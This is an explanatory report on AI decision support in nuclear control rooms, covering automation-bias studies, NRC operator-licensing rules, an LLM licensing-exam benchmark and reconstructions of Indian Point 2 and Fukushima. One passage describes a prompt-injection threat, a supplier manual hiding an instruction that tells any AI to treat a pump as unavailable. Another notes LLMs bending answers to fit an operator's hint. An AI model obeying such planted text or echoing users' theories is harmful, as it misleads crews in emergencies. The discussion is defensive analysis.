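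The participants' opinions were also mixed. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support slightly higher than the other groups did, including the group with the AI. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed 47 participants and found better performance and lower workload with the AI. They report greater situation awareness in the abstract, but warn in the introduction that the system may reduce it and encourage over-reliance. They also cite an earlier test in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal events at a nuclear plant. A support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

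### How often the person and the aid are wrong together

A short formula combines the two kinds of failure. Let *e* be the share of the aid's advice that is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the operator catches, and *r* the share of good advice that the operator rejects. The joint error rate is then

$$E=e(1-c)+(1-e)\,r.$$

The first term is the share of all advice that is wrong and that the operator follows, and the second is the share that is good and that the operator rejects. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time and the operator catches half of its errors but rejects 2% of its good advice, the joint error rate is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 4.4%. The table shows how this rate changes as the operator catches fewer errors.

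| Errors caught | Wrong advice followed | Good advice rejected | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 38% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

An operator who accepted all the advice would be wrong 5% of the time. Catching half of the errors would lower that rate by only 0.6 percentage points, and catching fewer than 38% of them would raise it.

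Skitka's figures fit this pattern closely. The aid failed in 12 of 100 events, either by staying silent or by giving a wrong instruction. The students caught 47% of these failures and responded wrongly to 5.6% of the events where the aid was right, so students with the aid were wrong 11.3% of the time. The aid alone would have been wrong 12% of the time, so the students' checking improved the result by less than one percentage point. Students without the aid were wrong 16.3% of the time.

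Time pressure probably lowers *c*, because checking takes time. Some of the Torino participants turned to the AI only when they no longer had time to follow the full procedure, which is also when they were least able to check its advice. The aid's error rate may also rise in a difficult accident. If it rose to 15% and the operator caught only 20% of the errors, the joint error rate would be 13.7%, about three times the original figure.

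Making operators more suspicious will also make them reject more good advice. If a warning raised the share of wrong advice they reject (*c*) from 50% to 70%, but raised the share of good advice they reject (*r*) from 2% to 5%, the joint error rate would rise from 4.4% to about 6.3%. However, the share of cases in which operators follow wrong advice would fall from 2.5% to 1.5%. The warning could therefore still be worthwhile, because a crew that rejects good advice still has its procedures and may lose only some time, while a crew that isolates the wrong generator may lose a way of cooling the core.

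### Licensed crews with a mistaken theory

Operators can also make mistakes without a computer's advice. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) reanalysed recordings of five licensed crews at the Halden simulator in Norway. In 2014, the crews had faced two simulated emergencies for which the procedures weren't enough.

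In the first, two of the plant's three steam generators leaked. The large leak in generator 3 hid most of the signs of the small one in generator 2. Only two crews found both leaks, one of them after a field operator, played by the researchers, phoned to report radiation in both generators. Two other crews sent someone to take samples but never asked for the results. Crews could plausibly blame the reading at generator 2 on radiation from the bigger leak nearby. Some had earlier blamed the reading at generator 3 on radiation from generator 2, then changed their minds about which generator was leaking but kept acting as if only one was.

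In the second emergency, crews that looked for leaks beyond what the procedure required were no slower than the others. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the procedures may have discouraged crews from looking for other causes, because the procedures didn't require a diagnosis. Five crews are too few to establish this, the simulator modelled a plant they didn't know, and no crew worked without procedures for comparison. But the result points to a drawback of symptom-oriented procedures.

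Communication also mattered. In the lowest-scoring crew, the reactor operator and the shift technical adviser suggested several times that the crew test generator 2. The supervisor had a different theory and didn't act on the suggestion, so the crew dropped it. In the first emergency, the best crew met often to compare ideas, and its supervisor read each procedure aloud in full before anyone acted. Crews with a technical adviser did no better than those without one, which is a reason to doubt that a language model in a similar role would help much by itself.

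An agent could even make communication worse. If an operator types a question on a private screen instead of asking it aloud, colleagues don't hear the question or the answer. If an agent had agreed with the supervisor of the lowest-scoring crew, the two crew members who doubted the theory would probably have found it harder to object. An agent might help more by announcing contrary evidence to everyone without being asked, as the field operator did by phone.

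### What a language model changes

Most of the aids in these experiments gave a short instruction, a diagnosis or a number. Stein cites one trial with a language model, in which GPT-4 helped clinicians assess patients with chest pain. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another, but average accuracy doesn't measure how often the clinicians caught the model's mistakes.

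A language model's wrong explanations could be more persuasive than the AI's notes in the Ohio State experiment. Those notes sometimes pointed to evidence against the AI's prediction, so an attentive nurse could notice the conflict. If a language model wrongly identifies generator A, its explanation will tend to support A and may leave out the reading that doesn't fit. The operator then has a well-argued case for the wrong answer and has to find the contrary evidence without help.

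The wording of a question can also affect the agent's answer. An operator who asks "Why is pressure falling?" may get a list of causes, while one who asks "Is generator A leaking?" may get an answer about that cause alone. The two might then give their supervisor conflicting reports from the same agent. The conflict could be a useful warning if the crew treats it as a sign of uncertainty.

Language models' tendency to follow a user's hint, described in the section on the KAERI and Carnegie Mellon agents, is probably the most serious of these problems. The joint error formula uses an average value of *c*, but an operator is much less likely to catch an error that matches their own theory. One of the Halden crews asked for a local sample to "back that up". The sample could still have contradicted them, whereas a language model's answer might be influenced by what the crew believes. Software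 could reduce this risk by recording the model's diagnosis from the plant readings before giving it the operator's opinion.

Explanations also take time to read. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 200-word explanation takes 50 seconds. The students in Manzey's study identified a fault with the aid's help in about 20 to 30 seconds on average, including their checks. An operator with only a minute may have to choose between reading the explanation and reading the instruments. It would be better for the agent to give its diagnosis in one line, with the one or two readings most likely to prove it wrong, and keep the rest for later.

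### Remedies and their evidence

One proposal is to have operators write down their own judgement before they see the advice. This prevents the agent from shaping their first impression and makes any disagreement visible. But operators can still abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. In the clinical studies Stein reviews, clinicians did this after seeing the advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Writing down a judgement could also strengthen operators' commitment to it, and the Halden crews had trouble because they held on to their first theory. The method seems best suited to decisions that leave enough time to compare the judgement with the advice properly, and a different person could make the comparison.

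Displays could also make advice look different from measurements, so that operators don't mistake a model's inference for a reading. This is sensible, but it won't necessarily make operators check the advice. The prediction in the Ohio State experiment looked distinct, and it outweighed all the other information. In a second flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, but this had no effect on how many wrong instructions the students followed.

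Giving the contrary evidence equal prominence may work better. Skitka also asked 61 students to imagine they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating, and the students knew how reliable each was. They showed no general preference for the computer, choosing to shut down the reactor in about two-thirds of cases whichever source recommended it. This suggests that much automation bias comes from failing to take in the other evidence, which a display can help prevent. However, the students were answering a questionnaire without time pressure, and Manzey's students often missed a contradiction that was in front of them.

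In Skitka's second flight experiment, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Telling participants that they must check every directive didn't help significantly either. Stein cites evidence that people make fewer errors when they feel personally accountable for the result, whereas having to comply with a procedure doesn't have the same effect. Assigning one named person to look for evidence against the agent's advice would therefore be more promising than asking the whole crew to be careful.

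Training has the best support. Skitka's students followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions after normal training, but 2.59 after training that explained automation bias and how to avoid it. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not help with events the aid failed to announce. Seeing the aid fail may be more effective. In Manzey's second experiment, 9 of 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of 44 who had seen it fail at the start.

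Most of that difference came from students who had only five correct diagnoses between the two failures. Of these students, none of the 22 who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, against 6 of the 22 who hadn't. After 20 correct diagnoses, 2 students who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, against 3 who hadn't. The groups are too small to prove that the benefit fades, but it would be unwise to assume that one bad experience protects an operator for years.

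Plants could include wrong advice in their regular simulator training at little extra cost. Trainers should use mistakes that the agent has actually made in testing, with its fluent explanations, because operators might recognise an invented mistake too easily. They should also include plenty of good advice, or crews may learn to reject whatever the agent recommends in the simulator.

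## Who may decide: operator licences, regulation and the AI tools in plants in 2026

Training can make a crew more willing to reject an agent's advice, but the law determines who makes the decision. In the United States, section 50.54(i) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes it a condition of a nuclear plant's operating licence that only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls. The main exception is for trainees, who may do so while a licensed operator is present and directing them.

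These conditions also bind older plants. *Continuation of CLB and conditions of renewed license*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), attaches them to every renewed licence. Most American reactors already run on renewed licences, according to the NRC text that Nuclear News quotes in *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

### Who may operate the controls

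According to the NRC, "controls" here means only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its *reactivity* (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away), such as the control rods. Paragraph (j) allows a plant to operate other equipment that may affect power or reactivity only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

Many of a crew's actions after a trip do not fit clearly into this scheme. Pumping borated water into the core changes its reactivity, so at least paragraph (j) applies. Closing the block valve behind a stuck relief valve arguably falls under neither paragraph, although closing it early would have stopped the leak at Three Mile Island. The crew keeps control of that valve because of its approved procedures and the NRC's 1981 criteria for emergency facilities.

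A language model can't hold an operator licence, because the NRC issues these to individuals. According to eCFR, the same rules also cover any individual whom a plant makes responsible for directing a licensed operator's work. This provision matters more for decision support. An agent that suggests isolating generator B is advising the crew. If management told crews to follow the agent unless they could show it was wrong, the agent would in effect be directing them, a job that legally belongs to a licensed person.

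Automatic systems already move control rods and are not treated as unlicensed operators. Many pressurised water reactors have a system that adjusts the rods to hold the coolant temperature steady, and the protection system drops them without operator action. Both are part of a plant design that the NRC has reviewed. A utility could argue that an agent that closes valves after an operator approves is the same kind of equipment, or that it is only a complex control that the operator uses. Under either argument, the remaining question is whether the utility may install the agent.

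Section 50.59 lets a plant make some changes without asking the NRC first, provided that, among other tests, the change brings no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or a malfunction. Nuclear News reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants show this with calculated risk figures. Engineers can take the figures for a pump from decades of failure records, but those for an agent would have to come from tests. By the same arithmetic as in the EvoTaskTree section, researchers would need 2,995 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. KAERI's alarm-driven agent had ten for each of two faults. The test tasks would also have to resemble the emergencies in which the plant meant to use the agent, which is harder to arrange than running enough of them. An adviser that only reads copies of the plant's data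 would be much easier to justify, because it adds no new way for a valve to move.

### Leaving the rules in an emergency

The safest action sometimes violates the plant's licence. A crew might need to cool the reactor faster than the licence allows because the core is close to boiling dry. Paragraph (x) of section 50.54 permits a reasonable departure from the licence if it is needed immediately to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires prior approval from, at minimum, a licensed senior operator, as the NRC explains in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*.

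This rules out automation that goes ahead after a set time unless somebody objects. A senior operator who is busy on the telephone and doesn't object hasn't approved anything, so an agent working this way could not lawfully carry out a departure.

An agent that only advises could still influence the decision, because it would change which alternatives are apparent. Document retrieval can quickly search a long licence for a permitted way to cool the core. If the search misses one, the senior operator may approve a departure from the licence that the plant didn't need. The model could also invent one, and the crew may then lose minutes on it while the reason for departing grows more urgent. This second error is also hard to measure in advance, and it is a reason for the agent to show the licence text itself rather than a summary.

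The law determines who approves but barely addresses how well they check, and the experiments in the previous section give reason to worry that they may check poorly.

### What the new Part 53 changes

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, an alternative set of rules for licensing new reactors, which it called the first new licensing framework in decades (NRC, 2026). Part 53 does not affect today's control rooms, but it shows how the regulator now thinks about operators and automation.

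Part 53 divides plants by whether their safety depends on people. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the design of a *self-reliant-mitigation facility* meets the safety criteria without relying on any human action to deal with an accident. Such a plant can use *generally licensed reactor operators* instead of operators the NRC licenses individually. Every other plant is an *interaction-dependent-mitigation facility* and needs operators and senior operators, much as plants do today. The table compares the main provisions with those of Part 50, using the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*.

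| Matter | Part 50 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the controls | Operator or senior operator | Operator, senior operator or generally licensed operator, depending on the plant |
| Operating other equipment that may affect power | Licensed operator at the controls must know and consent | Licensed operator must be monitoring plant conditions |
| Approving an emergency departure | At least a senior operator | At least a senior operator or generally licensed operator, depending on the plant |

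The middle row matters most for agents. Part 50 requires someone to consent to adjustments of such equipment, whereas Part 53 requires only that a licensed person watch the plant. Under Part 53, software could therefore, in principle, make a series of adjustments without separate consent for each one. That would be autonomous control under supervision, and the operator would have to watch for something that rarely happens, a task Bainbridge thought people do badly.

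Part 53 goes further for *load following*, in which a plant raises and lowers its output to match demand on the electricity grid. The plant must have a way to refuse a demand immediately if meeting it would threaten safety. According to the eCFR, an operator can do this, but an automated control system or an automatic protection system with more cautious limits than usual is enough without one. The monitoring requirement in the middle row also doesn't apply during load following.

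This does not permit a language model to run a reactor. Refusing a demand is a narrow decision that a fixed rule can make, and the default is safe because the plant stays in its current state. An emergency departure has no safe default, and for that decision Part 53 keeps a person in charge at every plant, including those whose safety case needs no human action.

### Rules that may soon change

Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, required the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists dozens of rules, and two of the large ones are relevant to this subject.

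The July 2026 proposal contains the change to section 50.59. None of the 17 provisions that Nuclear News picks out of its 550 pages concerns who may operate the controls. The American Nuclear Society expected the final version in December (*NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, 2026). The September proposal, by contrast, would revise Part 55, the rules on operator licences, among other rules. It would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" at both existing and new plants, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) on the trade site ISSSource.

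Both were still proposals in late October. By then the NRC had finished a narrower rule that lets companies reuse safety evidence from government demonstration reactors. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. More flexible licensing of staff would not necessarily give software more freedom, but designing an agent around the exact wording of today's rules is risky because they may change.

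### What a licence tests

Candidates for an operator's licence take a written examination and an operating test, and they must score at least 80% on the written part, with no rounding up. The NRC also requires them to perform at least five significant manipulations of the controls, either on the plant itself or on a simulator that matches it. It has corrected plants that misunderstood which equipment counts.

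Until 2021 candidates also sat a separate exam on general engineering, the Generic Fundamentals Examination. Its 50 four-option questions covered components such as pumps and valves, as well as reactor theory and thermodynamics. A typical topic would be how the margin to boiling changes when pressure falls at constant temperature. The NRC ended the separate exam in March 2022 and now tests this knowledge within each plant's written examination, according to its slides for *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026).

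Past exam papers are public. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (July 2026), Hwang, Lee and Alam, from Hanyang University in Seoul and the University of Illinois, used them to test Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters that can also read diagrams. The test covered all 14 papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, half for pressurised and half for boiling water reactors. It included 697 questions, as three had been deleted from the public copies.

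As downloaded, Gemma answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. Guessing would have scored about 25%. The group then trained it further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, each with a step-by-step explanation written by another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had been given the correct answer and some handbook passages. During the test, Gemma could also use passages from seven volumes of engineering handbooks that the NRC recommends to candidates. In the best setup, it scored 79.77% and passed 8 of the 14 papers.

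Most of the improvement came from the extra training. No version without it passed any paper, with or without the handbooks. Versions trained on questions with handbook passages attached scored a little over two percentage points lower than those trained without the passages. This may be because the explanations the model was trained on relied on different passages from the ones it saw, so it was learning to state facts that its passages didn't contain.

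Before the extra training, Gemma did better with handbook passages that followed the structure of the text, but afterwards it did better with passages of a fixed length. A plant that tuned its document search on a standard model and then trained the model further would therefore have to tune the search again.

The model's eight passes out of 14 could be due to chance rather than to knowing some papers better than others. A candidate with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, or about eight papers out of 14 on average. Passing 19 papers in 20 would require about 87% accuracy. With 697 questions, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 77% to 83%, so Hwang and colleagues are right to conclude that it approaches the standard but doesn't reliably meet it.

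The score may slightly overstate the model's ability. The group removed every training question whose wording matched a test question, but the NRC wrote about five questions in each exam by modifying older ones, and the originals could have stayed in the training set. The average was so close to the pass mark that one or two familiar questions could decide whether the model passed an exam.

Larger closed models would very likely do better. The group points out that GPT-4 passed American medical and legal examinations without special training, and much stronger models have appeared since. But all eight versions in the nuclear test were based on Gemma, so there is no score for a leading model.

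Even a perfect score would cover only the part of an operator's knowledge that matters least in choosing the next action. The exam papers contain no questions on emergency procedures, the limits in a plant's licence or the systems of a particular site, and they include nothing like the operating test. A model could answer every question on subcooling correctly and still be unable to state that Seabrook's crew must have more than 30°F of it before reducing injection. Each question also offers four options, one of them correct, and a crew in an accident cannot count on having such a list.

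Hwang and colleagues argue that reaching the pass mark would support using a model as a "digital co-pilot" alongside a licensed operator. But a pass has a narrower meaning for software than for people.

The written exam only has to catch gaps in theory, because human candidates who pass it have also spent many months in training and must take a simulator test before getting a licence. A language model's pass is evidence only of theoretical knowledge.

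### Why plants want models that run offline

Hwang and colleagues chose a mid-sized open model because, they say, utilities are often not allowed to send text about their plants to an outside company's computers. This restriction excludes the leading closed models, however well they score. They also argue that an inspector must be able to examine a decision aid's parameters, training data and document store in one place. Their own aid runs on a single workstation with no network connection.

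Emergencies are another reason to run the model on site. An earthquake or flood that damages a plant can also cut its outside lines, and the crew would then lose access to a model in a distant data centre just when they needed it. A workstation in the building would still need power, but a small battery can provide that.

The case has two weak points. First, only the finished system works offline. Gemini 3 Flash, a cloud model, wrote the explanations used in training. This exposed nothing confidential because the examination questions are public, but a plant training a model on its own emergency procedures in this way would have to send them to an outside provider or use a weaker local model to write the explanations. Second, the inspector couldn't examine everything, because Google publishes Gemma's parameters but not the text on which it first trained the model.

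Security rules have a similar effect. Section 73.54 of the federal regulations requires plants to protect computers used for safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyberattack. This requirement would probably cover an agent that advised the crew in an accident. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with broader performance standards. The parts under revision include Part 73, which contains the cybersecurity rule.

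The danger from an attacker depends a good deal on which way information can flow. Plants can use one-way links, which let readings leave the control system but let nothing back in. An AI adviser that receives data through such a link can detect falling pressure and recommend an action. An attacker who took it over could mislead the crew but couldn't open a valve. An agent that acts after approval needs a path back to the controls, and the plant has to defend that path for as long as it runs. This is a strong practical reason to limit agents to giving advice.

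A model that runs offline can still be manipulated through the documents it reads. For example, a supplier's manual could contain a hidden instruction telling any AI to treat a certain pump as unavailable. The manual would enter the document store through the usual process, and the agent might follow the instruction months later, during an accident. Plants would need to control what goes into the store as carefully as they control revisions to their procedures.

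### What regulators have concluded so far

In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing whether its existing rules could cope with AI. The review, published in October 2024, covered its regulations and more than 500 guides. The NRC describes its framework as generally sufficient, but says some areas need clarification or further guidance.

The gaps include training and human factors, meaning how people and equipment work together. These matter most for an emergency adviser. An ordinary display shows everyone the same value, and a trainer can teach what each value means. But an agent's answer can vary with the wording of the question, so a crew has to learn when to distrust a well-written answer. A plant that wanted to train and test its operators in this skill would have little official guidance to follow.

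In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators also published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The NRC is now working with French and German experts on a method for using language software in regulation. In the American part of the work, software classifies written reports of plant events and experts review the results. Several research projects on the NRC's list also apply AI to the regulator's own work, for example by using machine learning to plan inspections. A workshop at NRC headquarters on 15 September 2026 covered the agency's internal uses of AI and regulatory questions about the industry's use of it.

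An executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the two terms refer to the same technologies, so a plan to regulate "SI-enabled" monitoring is about ordinary AI tools.

A regulator can license AI without first requiring proof that it is reliable if the safety claim rests on something else. Researchers at the Halden project in Norway, whose simulator featured in the previous section, think the claim can rest on conventional systems around the AI. If a fixed circuit trips the reactor whenever pressure crosses a limit, a regulator can credit the circuit for safety and treat the AI's advice as an added benefit. The validator at Carnegie Mellon applies a similar idea to individual commands.

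This works well for an agent that acts, because a conventional system can block a bad command. It works less well for one that advises, because a licensed operator who acts on a false diagnosis has the authority to override much of the conventional equipment. The crew at Three Mile Island used that authority to cut the safety injection, and an adviser that encouraged such a mistake would defeat the protection without issuing any command itself.

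### What plants use AI for

The AI tools that plants have bought do much less than the agents in the research papers. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would install Neutron, a program from the start-up Atomic Canyon that searches the plant's technical and regulatory documents. Nuclearn, a company founded by former staff of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, sells software that sorts employees' reports of equipment problems and helps with other paperwork.

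These are office tasks, which differ from emergency advice mainly in how much time there is to catch a mistake. An engineer who asks which rule covers a valve test can open the document, see that the program cited the wrong clause and search again, losing a few minutes. A crew that asks the same program what to do about falling pressure may act on the answer before anyone opens the source.

Language models make citation errors often enough to matter. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Nuclear Compliance*, gave four commercial models a document search and 220 questions on an IAEA safety standard, then checked whether they cited the right clause. An exact match earned one point, and the right requirement with the wrong subclause earned half a point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.62, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 0.46. Because the average includes half points, the best model cited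 the exact clause in somewhere between 24% and 62% of its answers.

The ranking is less informative because each developer's model used a different search component. GPT-5.2's component scored lowest on a separate retrieval test, which may explain that model's result. Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the four models tested, also wrote the questions. All four models date from 2025, and their successors probably cite more accurately.

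A search tool can end up giving advice without any change to the software. If it holds the emergency procedures and operators can open it in the control room, somebody will eventually ask it what to do next. A plant that bought the tool for paperwork would then be using it as an emergency adviser without having tested it for that. Leaving the emergency procedures out of the index would prevent this, but engineers need to search them when they revise them. A simpler precaution is to keep the tool off the control room's computers until the plant has tested it for giving emergency advice.

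## The three kinds of support compared on two real accidents

In February 2000, a steam generator tube failed at Indian Point 2 in New York State. In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power to Unit 1 of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. No control room had a language model at either time, so what an LLM agent would have done is a thought experiment, and hindsight makes it easy to imagine an agent that notices exactly the right thing. But investigators reconstructed both accidents almost minute by minute, so we can check what information each kind of support would have had.

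### Indian Point 2: a tube failure the procedures covered

Indian Point 2 was a pressurised water reactor with four steam generators. Steam generator 24 had been leaking a few gallons a day before one of its tubes failed. The times below come from Consolidated Edison's *Manual Reactor Trip Following Steam Generator Tube Failure* (2001), the owner's report to the regulator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
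| 19:17 | Radiation monitors indicate a leak in generator 24 |
| 19:19 | Pressuriser level starts to fall, and the crew starts a second pump to top up the primary water |
| 19:29 | The crew trips the reactor by hand and declares an alert |
| 20:34 | The crew finishes isolating generator 24 |
| 21:02 | The crew starts the cooldown, which goes too fast |
| 21:05 | The crew starts safety injection by hand |
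| 22:50 | Primary pressure roughly equals the pressure in generator 24 |
| 07:16 | The crew stops the cooldown because two procedures conflict |
| 12:34 | Residual heat removal starts |
| 16:57 | The plant reaches cold shutdown |

According to the NRC's *Information Notice 2000-09* (2000), the crew promptly tripped the reactor, isolated the generator and lowered the pressure as the emergency procedures required. Nobody measured radioactivity above background outside the plant. Even so, the plant took nearly 22 hours to reach cold shutdown.

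The leak was easy to identify. A computer-based procedure would have needed only the radiation and pressuriser readings, and could have brought up the right instruction within a second or so. But the procedures complicated the response. Nothing required safety injection after the trip, so the crew moved to the procedure for an ordinary trip and isolated the steam generator under a separate instruction for tube leaks. It didn't enter the tube-rupture procedure until 21:13. Software that displayed one procedure at a time would have shown the crew in the correct place for an ordinary trip and could have drawn attention away from the tube-leak instruction.

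An agent with both texts and the live readings might have reminded the crew that the isolation was unfinished. KAERI's Co-Pilot took 11.5 seconds to answer, which would have been fast enough. A weighted ranking would not have helped, since no other option competed with isolating the leaking generator.

The first estimate of the leak rate could have misled an agent. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 17, 2000* (2000) gives it as about 90 gallons a minute. Consolidated Edison later calculated a peak of 109, and the NRC gives an initial rate of 146. If the highest figure is right, an agent that used the first estimate to predict when the pressuriser would run low would have overestimated the time left by at least 60%.

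#### Cooling too fast

The crew discussed the cooldown from 20:34 to 21:02, then opened valves that send steam straight to the condenser. Pressuriser level dropped so quickly that the crew had to start safety injection three minutes later. The cooldown reached 103°F an hour, slightly above the licence limit of 100°F, but it led to complications that delayed the rest of the recovery.

A computer-based procedure could have checked the cooldown against the limit every few seconds, but the result would have depended on how it calculated the cooldown. If the coolant had cooled by 15°F in the first three minutes, the rate would have been 300°F an hour, but a display of the total drop over the past hour would have shown a harmless-looking 15°F. A weighted ranking could have compared a fast cooldown with a slow one if somebody had prepared the scores beforehand. The ranking wouldn't have helped much,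 because the valves didn't respond as the crew expected.

The half-hour discussion would have given even a slow agent time to search the maintenance records. The crew had little outside help until the technical support centre opened at 20:59. A follow-up inspection by the NRC (2000) found that plant staff already knew the steam dump system behaved erratically at low flows under automatic control. An agent that retrieved this information could have advised the crew to open the valves gradually and watch the temperature.

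But testing the agent's command on a simulator first, which is a common check, would have failed here. The steam dump in the plant's training simulator responded ten times more slowly than the real one, so an agent that relied on this test could have approved the opening that caused the trouble. Vyas and Mercangöz's agents didn't face this problem because they had a perfect copy of their chemical plant.

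#### Two limits that no pressure could satisfy

The longest delay came the next morning. The recovery procedure allowed the crew to start residual heat removal only when the primary pressure was below 300 pounds per square inch. Another procedure required it to stop the reactor coolant pumps below 350, and the crew wanted to keep a pump running for normal pressure control. It therefore needed a pressure *p* with

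$$p<300\quad\text{and}\quad p\ge 350,$$

which doesn't exist. The NRC found that the company had lowered the first limit from 450 in August 1998 and hadn't tested the change, because it considered it administrative. The crew waited two hours for a revised procedure, issued under the emergency departure rule in section 50.54(x).

A computer-based procedure would only have marked the step as unmet. But software that compared the limits in all the procedures could have found the contradiction in 1998. A language model might help extract the limits from the text, but ordinary code can do the comparison.

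This was also the one decision at Indian Point that suited a weighted ranking. The crew could stop the pumps and control the pressure with an auxiliary spray, or wait for a new limit while the water level in generator 24 kept rising. At 10:00 the level was at 86% and rising by about 2% an hour, so it would have reached the top of the gauge at about 17:00. Workers went to pin the supports of the steam line in case it filled with water. Two hours is enough time to score two options on pressure control, delay and departure from the procedure.

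The auxiliary spray would probably have scored too high, though, because its written instructions omitted a step. When the crew used it that afternoon, the normal spray valves were still open and the water bypassed the pressuriser. Finding the cause took about an hour. The NRC discovered that a staff note had described this gap in July 1999, and that the plant had closed the note without adding the missing step.

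An agent that searched the plant's files could have found the staff note, the conflicting limits and the old value of 450. This is probably the strongest case for document retrieval in either accident, because the plant already had the knowledge, the crew had hours to use it, and engineers were available to check it. But the agent could have wrongly proposed a return to 450, when the company's later analysis supported only 370. It might also have taken the closed note as proof that the plant had fixed the problem. The control room log would also have been unreliable, because operators had left out the declaration of the alert and other major steps.

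### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: no power and no readings

Unit 1 was a boiling water reactor, in which the water boils in the reactor itself. Its *isolation condenser* could cool it without a pump. Steam flowed through pipes in a tank of cold water, condensed and ran back into the reactor. Each of the condenser's two loops had four motor-driven valves, and operators normally used only one to start and stop the flow.

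*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a Japanese government committee's interim report on the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), describes the accident. The reactor shut down when the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, and the condenser started six minutes later. The crew stopped it at 15:03 to avoid cooling the reactor by more than 55°C an hour, then ran one loop in short bursts. At about 15:37 the tsunami knocked out both the normal power and the batteries. The lamps showing the valve's position went dark, and nobody could remember whether it had last been open or shut.

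To contain leaks, a protective circuit was designed to close all the valves if a condenser pipe broke. This fixed rule also applied if the circuit lost its own current, so the power failure probably triggered it. The inner valves may have lost power before they could close fully. The Science Council of Japan (2017) likewise estimates that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser provided no cooling from then on.

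#### Was the condenser working?

The operators read their emergency procedures by torchlight. The procedures covered faults that began inside the plant and assumed working instruments and controls. A battery-powered computer version would have had the same gaps and no readings to display. A printed instruction to assume that the condenser valves had closed if battery power failed would have been more useful. A weighted ranking couldn't have helped, because whether the valves had closed was a question of fact.

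An agent running on its own battery, with the plant's drawings in its document store, could have explained the circuit in seconds if somebody had asked. But TEPCO staff already had the relevant knowledge. When the committee later asked them what such isolation valves do when power fails, they all thought the valves would close. During the first hours of the accident, nobody in the control room or the company's two emergency centres linked the loss of power to the valves closing.

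The wording of the question would therefore have been crucial. An operator who asked how long the condenser could run might have got the answer "about six hours", which was in the plant's procedures and true of a working condenser. That answer would have reinforced the mistake. An agent that listed the consequences of a power failure without being asked would have had a better chance of correcting it.

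#### What the falling water showed

At 16:42 the crew could read the reactor's water level again. The level fell by 60 centimetres in 14 minutes before the reading disappeared. At 17:15 engineers in the site's emergency centre calculated that the fuel would start to emerge from the water within an hour, but they still didn't conclude that the condenser had failed. At about 17:50 operators on their way to check the condenser tank turned back because of high radiation at the reactor building.

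Each clue should have lowered confidence in the condenser. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{P(\text{working}\mid\text{clue})}{P(\text{failed}\mid\text{clue})}=\frac{P(\text{working})}{P(\text{failed})}\times\frac{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{working})}{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{failed})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineers were 70% sure the condenser was working, and that a level falling this fast was nine times as likely if it had failed. Their confidence should have dropped to about 21%. The radiation was weaker evidence, because a ventilation failure could also have caused it. If the radiation was twice as likely with a failed condenser, their confidence should have dropped further, to about 11%. An agent could have combined the clues in this way, at least roughly, if somebody had entered them all.

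Simple rules did badly with the same evidence. Site superintendent Masao Yoshida reported a loss of emergency cooling at 16:45 because nobody knew the water level. Ten minutes later he withdrew the report because the gauge was working again, although the level was falling. A computer-based procedure that withdrew the report once the gauge worked would have made the same mistake within a second. Also requiring that the water level not be falling would have prevented it.

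An even more dangerous reading came at 21:19, when a gauge showed 20 centimetres of water above the fuel after more than five and a half hours with almost no cooling and no added water. The committee concluded that the emergency centres shouldn't have trusted it. An agent that relied on the latest reading would have reassured them, when it should have pointed out that the reading contradicted the 17:15 calculation.

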